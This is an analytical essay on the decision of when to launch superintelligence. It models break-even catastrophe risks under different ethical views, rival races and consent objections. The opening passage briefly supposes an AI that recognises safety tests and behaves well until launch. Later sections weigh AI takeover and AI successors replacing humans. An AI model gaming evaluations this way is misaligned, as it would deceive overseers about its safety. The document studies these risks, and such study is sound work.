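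A planner who knew the risk was 1 percent would launch at once. In the same scenario, a planner who does not know the risk waits 1.4 years on average when it is 1 percent, because more tests may be informative. Across all seven possible risks, testing in that scenario lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress after the first 1.3 years is faster, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, since good results justify launching sooner. These figures assume that a dangerous system fails tests as often as it would cause a catastrophe. If it could recognise a test and behave well until launch, passing would be much weaker evidence of safety.

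### Other dangers that superintelligence might remove

While humanity waits to build superintelligence, people die of ordinary causes, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also kill everyone. Damon Binder's 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, mentioned in the first section, models the second danger and leaves out the ordinary deaths. As Bostrom summarises the model, humanity should launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

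Safety here means the probability that the launch succeeds, 1 − p. With a background hazard of δ, humanity survives until time t and then launches successfully with probability e^(−δt) × (1 − p). Waiting raises the second factor at the proportional rate rp/(1 − p) and lowers the first at the rate δ. Setting these rates equal gives a threshold of p = δ/(δ + r), which is Bostrom's formula with δ in place of m₀ and no deaths after success.

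Binder's rule gives a threshold of 0.9 percent if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the threshold is 8.7 percent. Bostrom's threshold is 19 percent for the same rate of safety progress. The two use nearly the same mathematics, but their answers differ because Bostrom counts everyone's ordinary death as a harm of delay, while Binder counts only the end of humanity.

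The two losses can be combined. If a successful superintelligence would remove a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, Bostrom's threshold rises only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. If it would remove a hazard of 1 percent a year, the threshold rises to 24 percent. With ordinary deaths at today's rate, the 1 percent hazard raises the threshold from 6 to 14 percent. If superintelligence left the 1 percent hazard in place, Bostrom's threshold would fall slightly, to 17 percent, because success would bring fewer years of life.

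Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on protecting itself. As Bostrom describes the argument, faster growth could shorten this period and improve long-run survival even if it raised the danger in the near term. That supports assuming a high background hazard, which raises the probability of catastrophe at which launching now breaks even. But the argument concerns economic growth in general. If the economy keeps growing while superintelligence is delayed, people become richer and more willing to pay for safety, which would benefit a later launch.

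AI itself might raise the hazard before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could help people make new bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or raise the stakes enough to cause a major war. He thinks a sudden rise in mortality around that time is more likely than a sudden fall. If the yearly hazard doubled to 1 in 20, the threshold would rise from 19 to 32 percent. A cure for ageing without superintelligence would have the opposite effect. With 3 percent discounting and a life after success that is twice as good, the threshold would fall from 25 to 11 percent if people already lived 1,400 years. Without discounting, it would fall to 0.3 percent.

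### Waiting in Jones's running-time model

Houlden's 2024 post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends Jones's running-time model, in which the danger recurs every year that the AI runs. One of its two additions is growth of 2 percent a year without AI, which lowers the highest yearly risk at which the planner would turn on an AI that brings 10 percent growth. With a 2 percent discount rate, that limit falls from 1.67 percent to about 1.1 percent under log utility and 0.6 percent at γ = 2. At γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner therefore never turns the AI on, whereas in Jones's version the planner runs it for four and a half years.

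The other addition is a pause that makes the AI safer. Houlden considers an AI that brings 30 percent growth with a yearly risk of 1 percent, and a six-month pause that lowers the risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare in only a few cases, all with low curvature, and the largest gain is 3.27 percent. When the planner can choose the length of the pause and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause in one case is five years, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.6 percent. With a lower discount rate, the best pause is 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27 percent.

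Houlden reported in August 2025 that the code for these longest-pause results contained an error, and that the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses at more settings. The six-month result also seems to understate the benefit of pausing. At γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, the same model gives a gain of about 0.2 percent from a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 to 0.9 percent. Running the AI raises welfare by only about 1 percent at that curvature, so a six-month delay loses very little welfare, less than the small reduction in extinction risk adds.

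### A rival who will launch anyway

The calculations so far assume that nobody else launches during the wait. If a rival is certain to launch in exactly one year, the threshold doesn't change. In the worked case it is still better to use the year to reduce the risk from 50 to 45 percent and launch just before the rival does. Bostrom makes a similar point about a leading company that uses up its lead on safety work, whose pause ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months, which could cover the 3.6 months of fastest progress in his multiphase model but probably not the year after it.

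If nobody knows when the rival will launch, each year of waiting brings some chance that the rival goes first. Call that yearly hazard λ and the rival's probability of catastrophe q. The comparison between launching now and waiting slightly longer then gives a threshold of

p = (m₀ − m₁ + λq) / (m₀ + r + λ)

Suppose our own risk falls by 10 percent a year and the rival's risk is 50 percent. If the rival launches at a rate λ of 20 percent a year, the threshold rises from 19 to 38 percent. At 100 percent a year it is 46 percent, and as λ increases further it approaches the rival's own risk. The threshold rises only if the rival's launch is more dangerous than ours or its success would be worth less to us. Otherwise we lose nothing if the rival goes first.

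Two rivals can easily each believe that the other's launch would be worse than their own. If both have a risk of 30 percent, and each thinks the other's is 50 percent, both will launch immediately when λ is 20 percent, although each would have waited alone. The same happens if they agree that both risks are 30 percent but each values the other's success at only 80 percent of its own. The break-even risk is then 34 percent.

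Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies real options theory to the race to AGI. Economists use this theory to decide when to make an investment they can't undo, and it normally favours delay when the outcome is very uncertain. For example, a company can't recover the cost of drilling an oil well if the price of oil collapses, so it may do better to wait before drilling. Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. He explains this with a preemption game, in which each side gains by moving before the other and the existential risk depends on what the players do. An ordinary investor can lose only the money spent, but Tan's model removes that limit.

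### How little anyone knows about the rate of progress

All these thresholds depend on r, and nobody has measured it. Bostrom's tables run from no progress to 99 percent a year, which lowers the threshold from 97 percent to 0.5 percent. He says some of the values may be unrealistically extreme. The rates in his multiphase model and in Houlden's extension are also assumptions. Measuring r would require comparable estimates of the risk at different dates, and experts disagree widely even about the risk today. Their estimates could also fall because researchers learned the danger was smaller than they had feared, without having made anything safer.

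The assumption that risk falls by a constant proportion each year is a guess. If it falls by 10 percent a year, going from a 50 to a 25 percent risk takes 6.6 years, the same time as going from 2 to 1 percent. The last few points might be much harder to remove, or one discovery might remove most of the risk at once.

The derivation above gives a rule that doesn't need a constant r. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than m₀(1 − p) − m₁. At a risk of 50 percent, the required reduction is 1.2 percentage points with Bostrom's hazard and 0.3 points at today's death rate. Using today's death rate, someone who puts the current risk at 50 percent and accepts the 1,400 years should prefer to wait if a year of research would lower the risk to 49.6 percent.

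Uncertainty about r usually favours waiting, because people can check after a short time whether research is working and launch then if it isn't. If research has a 10 percent chance of halving the risk every year and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing, the threshold for launching at once is 26 percent. It would be 97 percent if research were sure to fail.

Delay could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom notes that if progress in hardware and algorithms continued while AI development stopped, AI might advance explosively once development resumed. If the risk rises with every year of waiting, r is negative and waiting has no benefit, so the relevant alternative to launching now is again never launching.

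## Counting the people who would live later

In his 2026 calculations, Bostrom treats extinction as the loss of the rest of each living person's life and gives no weight to later generations. In earlier work, he gave later generations full weight and concluded that almost any delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

### A small risk against a long delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the number of people the universe could hold. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If people turned each star's energy into computing power and ran human minds on it, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ lives a century. About 10²⁹ potential lives would then be lost for each second that colonisation was delayed. Bostrom's more cautious estimate assumes ten billion biological people around each star, which gives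 a loss of about 10¹⁴ potential lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to justify the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while delays to colonisation would realistically last only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a 1 percent chance of losing it is as bad as ten million years of delay. Bostrom accordingly considers cutting existential risk by one percentage point to be worth more than ten million years of delay. The size of the population doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both losses. The "astronomical waste" in his title is the loss from delay, but later writers usually use the phrase for the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*.

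Bostrom thought that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of his conclusion. Extinction would deprive existing people of their chance of enormously long lives, so these utilitarians too should care about safety. They should also care about speed, because some existing people die every day.

In the comments under *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett supposes that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, or 680 million in all, which is 8.3 percent of everyone alive. If AI medicine would have saved them, the pause would harm present people far more than the one-percentage-point reduction in risk would help them. On the impersonal view, the same reduction would justify a delay of ten million years.

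### What refusing now leads to

The impersonal view doesn't always favour caution. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from Bostrom. Suppose a successful launch brings a billion years of good life, and every year counts the same. If refusing to launch now only delays that future by a century, and the later launch is perfectly safe, then W is a billion years minus a hundred. The break-even probability is 100/1,000,000,000, or one in ten million.

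The other rows change only what happens after a refusal. In the last two, a humanity that never builds superintelligence survives for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species.

| What follows if nobody launches now | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| A century's delay, then a safe launch | 0.00001% |
| A century's delay with a 1% chance that something else kills everyone first | 1% |
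| A century's delay, then a launch with a 5% risk | 5% |
| A 10% chance that nobody ever launches, otherwise a century's delay and a safe launch | 10% |
| Nobody ever launches | 99.9% |

With a future this long, the delay hardly matters. The break-even probability is almost exactly the chance that humanity loses the long future anyway after refusing to build superintelligence. Someone who counts future people and puts the risk of launching today at 20 percent should therefore ask whether the chance of losing that future by waiting is above or below 20 percent. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists ways that waiting could go wrong, including a short moratorium that becomes a permanent ban.

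This is also why Jones's planner, who cares a great deal about later generations, can accept a risk of about 91 percent when AI halves mortality. The planner's only alternative is never to launch.

### Whether never existing harms anyone

The main argument for leaving future people out is that never existing harms nobody. On this view, if humanity died out tomorrow, the eight billion people alive now would be the only victims. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

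The same reasoning gives an unwelcome result about miserable lives. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive now will suffer terribly and die young. Not conceiving benefits nobody, because no child then exists to be better off. Yet nearly everyone thinks the child's suffering is a reason not to conceive. Many defenders of the person-affecting view therefore hold that a possible person's suffering counts against creating them, while their happiness doesn't count in favour. This rule has a worse consequence for humanity's future, because any long future will include some miserable lives. If only the misery counts, preventing that future would be an improvement.

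John Broome raised a different problem in *Weighing Lives* (2004) by comparing a world without a certain child, a world where the child has a decent life and a world where the same child has an excellent one. If adding a happy child leaves a world exactly as good as before, both worlds with the child are as good as the world without, and so as good as each other. But the excellent life is better for the child. Defenders of the person-affecting view can answer that a world with the child is neither better than, worse than nor equal to a world without. This avoids the contradiction but makes many comparisons impossible. Launching now and launching in ten years would lead to different people being born, so the view might provide no ranking of the two.

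Extinction may also harm people who already exist, even if it shortens nobody's life. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile and the last people live out normal lives. He thinks most of us would be devastated, and that much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point. Bostrom's life-expectancy figures omit this loss, though he notes that people may also care about future generations.

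It isn't clear how strong that concern is. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported in 2019 that most people, when asked in the plainest terms, didn't judge extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. When the question described a very good long-term future for the survivors, most people did. Barnett imagines two cases. In one, everyone alive gets 100 years in utopia, then humans die out painlessly and aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two brutal years and a painful death, and different humans take their place. He suspects most people would choose utopia. They probably would, but present people gain so much from that choice that even someone who cared a lot about humanity's survival might make it.

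Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only existing people matter, going from peace to the 99 percent war is 99 times as bad as going from that war to extinction. Parfit thought the step to extinction was much worse, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could continue for a very long time. Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 calculations differ on the same point, whether to count people who would live later.

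### Delay changes who is born

Another argument for leaving future people out is about identity. Each person comes from one egg and one sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, someone else would exist. Launching superintelligence rather than postponing it would change nearly everyone's schedule, and within a few generations the two choices would lead to entirely different people. Nobody born after a launch could complain that waiting would have been better for them, since they would not have existed if the launch had been delayed.

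Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and he used it to argue against relying only on harm to particular people. In one of his cases, a society uses up its resources, enjoys a higher standard of living for two centuries and leaves its descendants much poorer. Because the policy changes who is born, those descendants are not worse off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit still thought the policy was a bad choice. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have worse lives than the others would have had.

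The identity argument also applies less well to extinction than to delay. A delay replaces some future people with others who could be expected to live about as well, while extinction leaves no one in their place. Ignoring that difference requires the earlier claim that never existing is no loss.

About 130 million babies are born every year, so a twenty-year wait would add about 2.6 billion people. A planner who counts only people alive today would ignore these people when choosing how long to wait, but would have to count them once the wait was over. The planner might then reject the launch date that had seemed best twenty years earlier.

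In the blog post *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, probably from the first half of 2026, Nicholas Decker argues for building AGI. He believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. He admits that the people who would come to exist without AGI would refuse the deal. But he argues that the smallest change would replace them with other people, so we would have to offer the deal to everyone who could ever have existed, which would simply be utilitarianism.

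So Decker leaves future people out because he thinks the right choice on that wider view is "essentially unknowable", not because of identity alone. He can imagine an equally good future for every terrible one. This claim about evidence is doubtful here. Nobody can predict whether one set of future people would be happier than another, but if AI kills everyone, there will certainly be no human lives.

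Decker also calls extinction a reshuffling of deaths that were going to happen anyway, and says that death doesn't matter to the dead. If so, immortality is valuable only for the extra life it contains. Extinction takes away life too, so he can't count the years gained from AGI without counting the years lost to a failed launch.

### One percent for every year saved

One of Barnett's critics in the comments agreed that, if future lives count for nothing, a pause is worthwhile only if each year of it cuts the risk by more than about 1 percentage point, roughly the share of people who die in a year. According to habryka, continuing to follow this rule would probably end humanity within a century.

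The reply to habryka, that the choice wouldn't keep recurring, holds if the launch succeeds. With Bostrom's figures, the yearly risk of death would then fall to about 0.07 percent, so avoiding a year's delay in any later venture would justify only 0.07 percentage points of risk. Even if people took that risk every year for a century, the total would be about 7 percent, not the 63 percent in habryka's objection.

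The objection is stronger when success is unlikely. Suppose that every year someone offers a technology with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and a 0.1 percent chance of extending everyone's life to 1,400 years. Accepting it once raises life expectancy from 40 to about 41 years, so people who consider only their own life expectancy would accept it every year. After a century, there would be a 61 percent chance that humanity was extinct and a 6 percent chance that people were living the longer lives. No earlier generation had such an offer, but a generation that did would have a reason to keep accepting until it either died out or gained the longer lives.

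### AI successors with valuable lives

The impersonal argument for caution usually assumes that human extinction would leave nothing of value. Barnett points out that this would be true of a giant asteroid but perhaps not of AI, because the AIs that replaced humans might build an intergalactic civilisation. He thinks a consistent utilitarian should have no preference between humans and equally happy AIs, and that the usual case for delay therefore depends on favouring the human species. He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but he considers speeding up AI the more pragmatic choice for them if the risk is low, for instance below 15 percent.

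Some cases are hard to classify as extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but digital emulations of human minds carried on. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the claim that permanently losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe is a separate premise that needs its own defence. The break-even formula doesn't need this classification, only C, the value of what follows.

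Let v be the value of the AIs' future as a share of the value of success. Then C = vS, and the formula becomes

p∗ = (1 − W/S) / (1 − v)

If the AIs' future is worth half as much as a successful one, the break-even probability doubles, from one in ten million to one in five million in the century-delay example. It would reach 10 percent only if the AIs' future were worth 99.9999 percent as much as a successful one. If the AIs' future were worth as much or more, the takeover would be no loss on the impersonal view.

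The argument therefore depends on whether the expected value of v is at least 1. Barnett says AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than ours, the uncertainty is symmetric, and we should suspend judgment. But uncertainty in both directions doesn't make the average 1. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the AIs have no experiences and an 80 percent chance that their lives are worth exactly as much as ours. Then v is 0.8 on average, and the century-delay figure rises only to one in two million. For the average to be 1, the conscious AIs would have to be worth 25 percent more than humans. They might be, since they could be happier or more numerous, but nobody has evidence either way.

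Barnett replies that many effective altruists accept functionalist theories, under which the right computation is enough for consciousness, and that few advocates of delay have argued in writing that AIs will lack it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind disagreements about AI risk, gives his complaint a little support. It identified seven chains of argument, from six speakers, in which AI makes humans obsolete or succeeds them. Only three of these, from two speakers, relied on the idea that a world without consciousness has no value.

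Even conscious AIs might care about the wrong things. One commenter argued that shared genes and culture pass human values to the next generation more reliably than anyone can pass them to an AI. Barnett answered that AIs will learn from human data, and that the values of people now alive also disappear through ordinary generational change. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, another participant argued that the kind of beings created may matter much more than their number, and that other humans who reflect carefully have some chance of reaching conclusions like his own. If most of the future's value comes from the few people who deliberately try to create it, v could be close to zero even in a universe full of conscious AIs.

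### Combining the two views

In a LessWrong comment, Bostrom suggested treating the person-affecting view as one part of a mixed view. It has surprisingly little influence in such a mixture if future lives also count at anything like full value. He had already concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that some mixed views lead to much the same priority on safety.

Suppose the choice is between launching now and launching safely in a century, when everyone now alive will have died. Success gives eight billion people 1,400 years each, followed by a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time. If the later people count for nothing, the break-even probability is 97 percent. If a year of their lives counts one-millionth as much as a year of life for someone alive now, it falls to 51 percent. If it counts one-thousandth as much, the break-even probability is about 0.1 percent.

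Someone who rejects such tiny weights could instead decide how much the whole future matters compared with present people's 1,400-year lives. That changes the launch-now threshold and the best wait. With a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the results are:

| Value of all later lives, compared with 1,400 years for everyone now alive | Launch-now threshold | Best wait |
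|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 9 years |
| Equal | 10% | 17 years |
| 10 times | 2% | 39 years |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 67 years |

These figures assume that nothing else threatens humanity during the wait. If humanity also faced a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from another cause, and a successful launch would remove that risk, the threshold in the last row would rise to 1.2 percent.

One LessWrong commenter, who gave some weight to common-sense ethics, said he would accept an existential risk of about 0.1 percent to avoid a one-year delay. At today's death rate, that implies valuing the whole future at about six and a half times present people's long lives. Another participant called the rate very aggressive and doubted that any government would accept a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner.

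Nobody knows the right weight, so some philosophers prefer to model the decision as bargaining among moral views. In his comment, Bostrom mentions a "moral parliament", in which each view has delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be correct. A crude version gives the views equal influence by scoring each one's best option as 1 and never launching as 0, then averaging the scores. Starting from the same 50 percent risk, the best wait under this method is between 14 and 15 years. Compared with the 9.4-year wait that is best for people now alive, this shortens their 910-year life expectancy by about 29 years and lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to 11 percent.

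Present people give up little under this compromise, because waiting a few years too long does them little harm. Bostrom proposed a similar bargain over resources, which *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses. He suggested that if what is best for humanity conflicts with what is best for the universe, people could keep the Milky Way and devote the other hundred billion or so galaxies to maximizing pleasure.

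No such bargain is needed if refusing to launch now means that nobody ever launches. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then 97 percent for present people and 99.9 percent under the impersonal view in the million-year example, so any mixture of the two gives a figure in between.

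## Objections to imposing the gamble on everyone

The break-even figures above describe what would be best for a whole population, but a few companies and governments will decide whether to build superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put P(doom) at about 10 to 25 percent in interviews and have kept building. Some critics argue that even a correct break-even figure would not entitle these people to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

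### The taxi driver and the bridge

Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge starting to lift and asks his passengers, you and your two closest relatives, whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has more reason for restraint than the driver because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe from an AI model, the stakes are far larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

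The jump is also not worth the risk under the break-even formula. For a passenger with 40 years left, saving five minutes justifies a risk of death of about one in four million. A product release is a similar case if its benefits are modest. If a new chatbot were worth one extra day of life to everyone, the break-even probability of catastrophe would be about 0.007 percent. The taxi differs from Bostrom's case, in which the passengers are dying and could live 1,400 years if they got across the bridge. Häggström's objection to Bostrom therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe being unknown and on the passengers not having given permission.

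Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. He says only that his own limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, so he doesn't derive his limit from expected deaths.

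He also warns against applying a risk limit separately to each release. If a company accepts a 2 percent risk for GPT-5, it would presumably accept the same for GPT-6, and so would its competitors. After 35 such releases, humanity's chance of having survived would be 0.98³⁵, or 49 percent. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent. These figures assume that every release brings a new and independent danger. If the releases all shared one flaw, the total risk would be lower, because surviving the early ones would be evidence that the flaw was harmless.

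Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent for a few people risking everything. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". Their report is dated 1946, so it can't show exactly what the decision-makers knew at the time of the test. Häggström points to similar wording in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, where the company called for more research into whether such models could replicate themselves and gather resources.

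### Who would have to agree

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but Häggström accepts that this rule doesn't carry over to projects that affect everyone. Nobody could build anything large if each person had a veto. Without individual vetoes, some people will bear risks they never agreed to, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this no longer counts as informed consent. Häggström instead asks for collective consent through democratic elections, with well-informed voters and AI risk at the centre of the campaign.

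Häggström pressed this objection in *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom's 2026 paper. He asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone launches superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist. He also faults Bostrom for choosing to study only the interests of existing people and leaving the impersonal view to later work that Bostrom may have no time to write. Bostrom does state that restriction, and he says that his analysis supports no particular policy. But he ends with practical advice, to move quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pause before deploying it, and policymakers could easily remember that advice without the restriction.

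Decker answers the objection by pointing out that people impose risks on others all the time. A driver may run somebody over, and anyone who talks to a neighbour may pass on the flu. Decker concludes that risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself, so the argument has to be about numbers. Häggström agrees with the premise and accepts that crossing a street carries a tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe.

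Traffic is a fairly strong precedent for imposing a risk without individual consent, but a country that finds its roads too deadly can change the rules, and nobody could do that after a failed launch of superintelligence. Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year, which gives each person close to a 1 percent chance of dying that way over a lifetime. Society accepts this risk without asking each person to agree to it, but legislators set the speed limits and voters can replace the legislators.

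Another answer is that a ban would also be imposed on people who never agreed to it. Someone with a fatal illness might want to take the gamble, and a majority vote against it would take away their only chance of survival. Häggström's rule gives that person one vote, like everyone else. So requiring majority consent still sacrifices some people's interests to others', although the people who lose get a vote.

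A majority can also reject a gamble that benefits people on average. In the earlier example, where only a tenth of people get the longer life, the break-even probability of catastrophe for the average person was 77 percent. The other nine-tenths gain nothing, so if they voted in their own interest, they would reject any risk.

Defenders of an early launch might reply that voters misunderstand their own interests. Häggström expects this reply and calls it a kind of paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose taking a 95 percent risk of killing everyone to give people radically longer lives.

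### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of 3 percent

In his go/no-go calculation, Bostrom takes P(doom) to be the probability that everyone dies, but he notes in footnote 21 that it could more generally be the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. A critic on LessWrong objected to this broader definition with an example in which somebody could give 3 percent of people a life of 1,400 years by killing the other 97 percent today. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 (0.03 × 1,400), so the trade would count as an improvement under the formula, but the critic thought that nearly everyone would be horrified by it.

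The critic then argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the killing, because a failed gamble leaves nobody alive, while the 3 percent who survive the killing, about 250 million people, could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should therefore like the gamble less. The critic was willing to change the details to remove other differences between the two cases, for instance by choosing the victims at random or in whole circles of family and friends.

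Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive, and expects humanity to survive if nobody launches. The baseline is then worth 40 + 1,400 = 1,440 years per person. The killing is worth 42 + 1,400 = 1,442, so it is still slightly better than the baseline. The gamble, at a 97 percent risk, is worth only 0.03 × 2,800 = 84, and its break-even probability falls to 49 percent. Concern for the future thus explains why the gamble is worse than the killing, but it doesn't explain why the killing is wrong. Most people would say the killing is wrong because it violates the victims' rights.

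Jones's running-time model also implies that losing a tenth of humanity for certain lowers expected welfare exactly as much as a 10 percent chance of losing everyone, because it multiplies the number of people by the welfare of each.

Bostrom replied by appealing to diminishing value and the distribution of gains and losses, which the go/no-go model leaves out. Diminishing value doesn't answer the objection, because he applies it to each person's own years of life and the calculation treats everyone alike. A 30 percent chance that everyone dies therefore still counts the same as the certain death of 30 percent of people. The critic made this point about the later models too. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32 percent, which the model counts the same as killing about a third of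 the population.

Bostrom's point about distribution does distinguish the two cases. Choosing victims at random gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years of life. Some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and they could prefer the gamble because everyone shares its result. But in the 97 cases out of 100 where the gamble fails, its outcome is more equal only because it also kills the 3 percent whom random selection would have spared.

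Bostrom's best reply is that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the same number of people die. This works for a legislature that decides not to ban AI, but less well for a company that launches a system it believes has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. The distinction also weakens his comparison with surgery. If causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, deaths from a failed launch should count for more than the same number of deaths from old age that occur because nobody launched.

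### Rich and poor, old and young, sick and well

In Jones's models, the people with the lowest incomes have the most to gain from growth. His launch model gives a cutoff of 4.9 percent at γ = 2 for someone with average American consumption, about $40,000 a year. If everyone's consumption grew at the same rate, the cutoffs for other people would be:

| Yearly consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved |
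|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 21% | 42% |
| $20,000 | 10% | 33% |
| $40,000 | 4.9% | 29% |
| $80,000 | 2.4% | 27% |

Longer lives narrow the gap, since rich and poor people both value extra years. The table can't cover much poorer people, because Jones's utility function gives life a value of zero at about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and their lives are worth living, so the function can't be used to set a cutoff for them.

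Bostrom adds that the risk a person should accept depends on age and health. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year and later years aren't discounted, a person with one year to live should want to launch now at any risk below 90 percent, while a person with 60 years left should want to only if the risk is below 13 percent. Quality of life matters when people discount later years. At a 3 percent discount rate, a person with 40 years left should want to launch now at any risk below 32 percent if life would become ten times better, or below 15 percent if it would only stay as good as it is.

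The amounts at stake differ too. Suppose today's risk is 30 percent. An immediate launch gives everyone a life expectancy of 980 years. Waiting eight years raises this to about 1,075 for the person with 60 years left and lowers it to about 250 for a person with five. The younger person therefore loses about 95 expected years from an immediate launch, while the older one loses about 730 from the delay.

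Giving extra weight to the worst-off, which philosophers call prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch, partly because old and sick people can't wait for better odds and poor people have less to lose. Bostrom replies to the objection that poor countries have younger populations by noting that this narrows the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor countries but doesn't close it.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that a tenth of people have five years left and the rest have 44, which keeps the average at 40. The launch-now threshold still has the form (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), with m₀ now the weighted average of the two groups' mortality hazards:

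| Weights | Launch-now threshold |
|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 27% |
| People with 5 years left count double | 34% |
| People with 44 years left count double | 23% |

If people voted in their own interests and the majority decided, the threshold would be 17 percent, the best threshold for someone with 44 years left. Häggström's consent rule would thus lead to a later launch than a rule based on everyone's combined life expectancy, even if every voter accepted Bostrom's assumptions. Children, who couldn't vote, have more years to lose than most voters.

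Giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an early launch only if the old count as worse off than the young. They do if we measure by years left to live, but not if we measure by years already lived. Bostrom rejects measuring by years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less. Bostrom prefers to compare the total length of people's lives. By that measure, people of about 80 are the worst off in rich countries, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. This also favours an earlier launch, although he leaves the result for poor countries open.

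The "full cup" view, on which a life is complete at about seventy, favours a later launch. It implies that success is worth less, because most of the extra years add little. It also gives priority to the young, who might die before reaching their full share, over people past seventy, who have already had theirs. And an early launch could kill the young while they still have much to lose. Bostrom objects that people confuse old age with its present miseries, but this is less persuasive as a reply to the fairness argument. Even if a 75-year-old would enjoy another century, one can still think that a child should reach adulthood before anyone gambles with the child's life to provide that century.

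### Grandchildren, and a world that continues

An old person may want an early launch for their own sake but a later one for a grandchild's. Bostrom agrees, but he points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and he thinks the two concerns roughly cancel out. If the planner gives extra weight to the old, the concerns cancel less fully, because the old mostly care about people younger than themselves. This slightly favors a later launch.

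This reasoning works for relatives because they can gain from a launch as well as lose. It doesn't work for someone who wants their country, their language or humanity to carry on. Such a person already expects these things to survive without superintelligence, so a launch puts them at risk and offers little in return. If people value the world's continuing as much as y years of their own life, the break-even probability becomes

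p∗ = (S − W) / (S + y)

At a 3 percent discount rate, W is 18.2 and S is 32.6, which gives a cutoff of 44 percent. If people value the world's continuing as much as the rest of their own lives, the cutoff falls to 28 percent, and if they value it five times as much, it falls to 12 percent. The calculation includes no unborn person's interests, so even a strict person-affecting view must count people's wish for the world to continue if it counts what existing people want.

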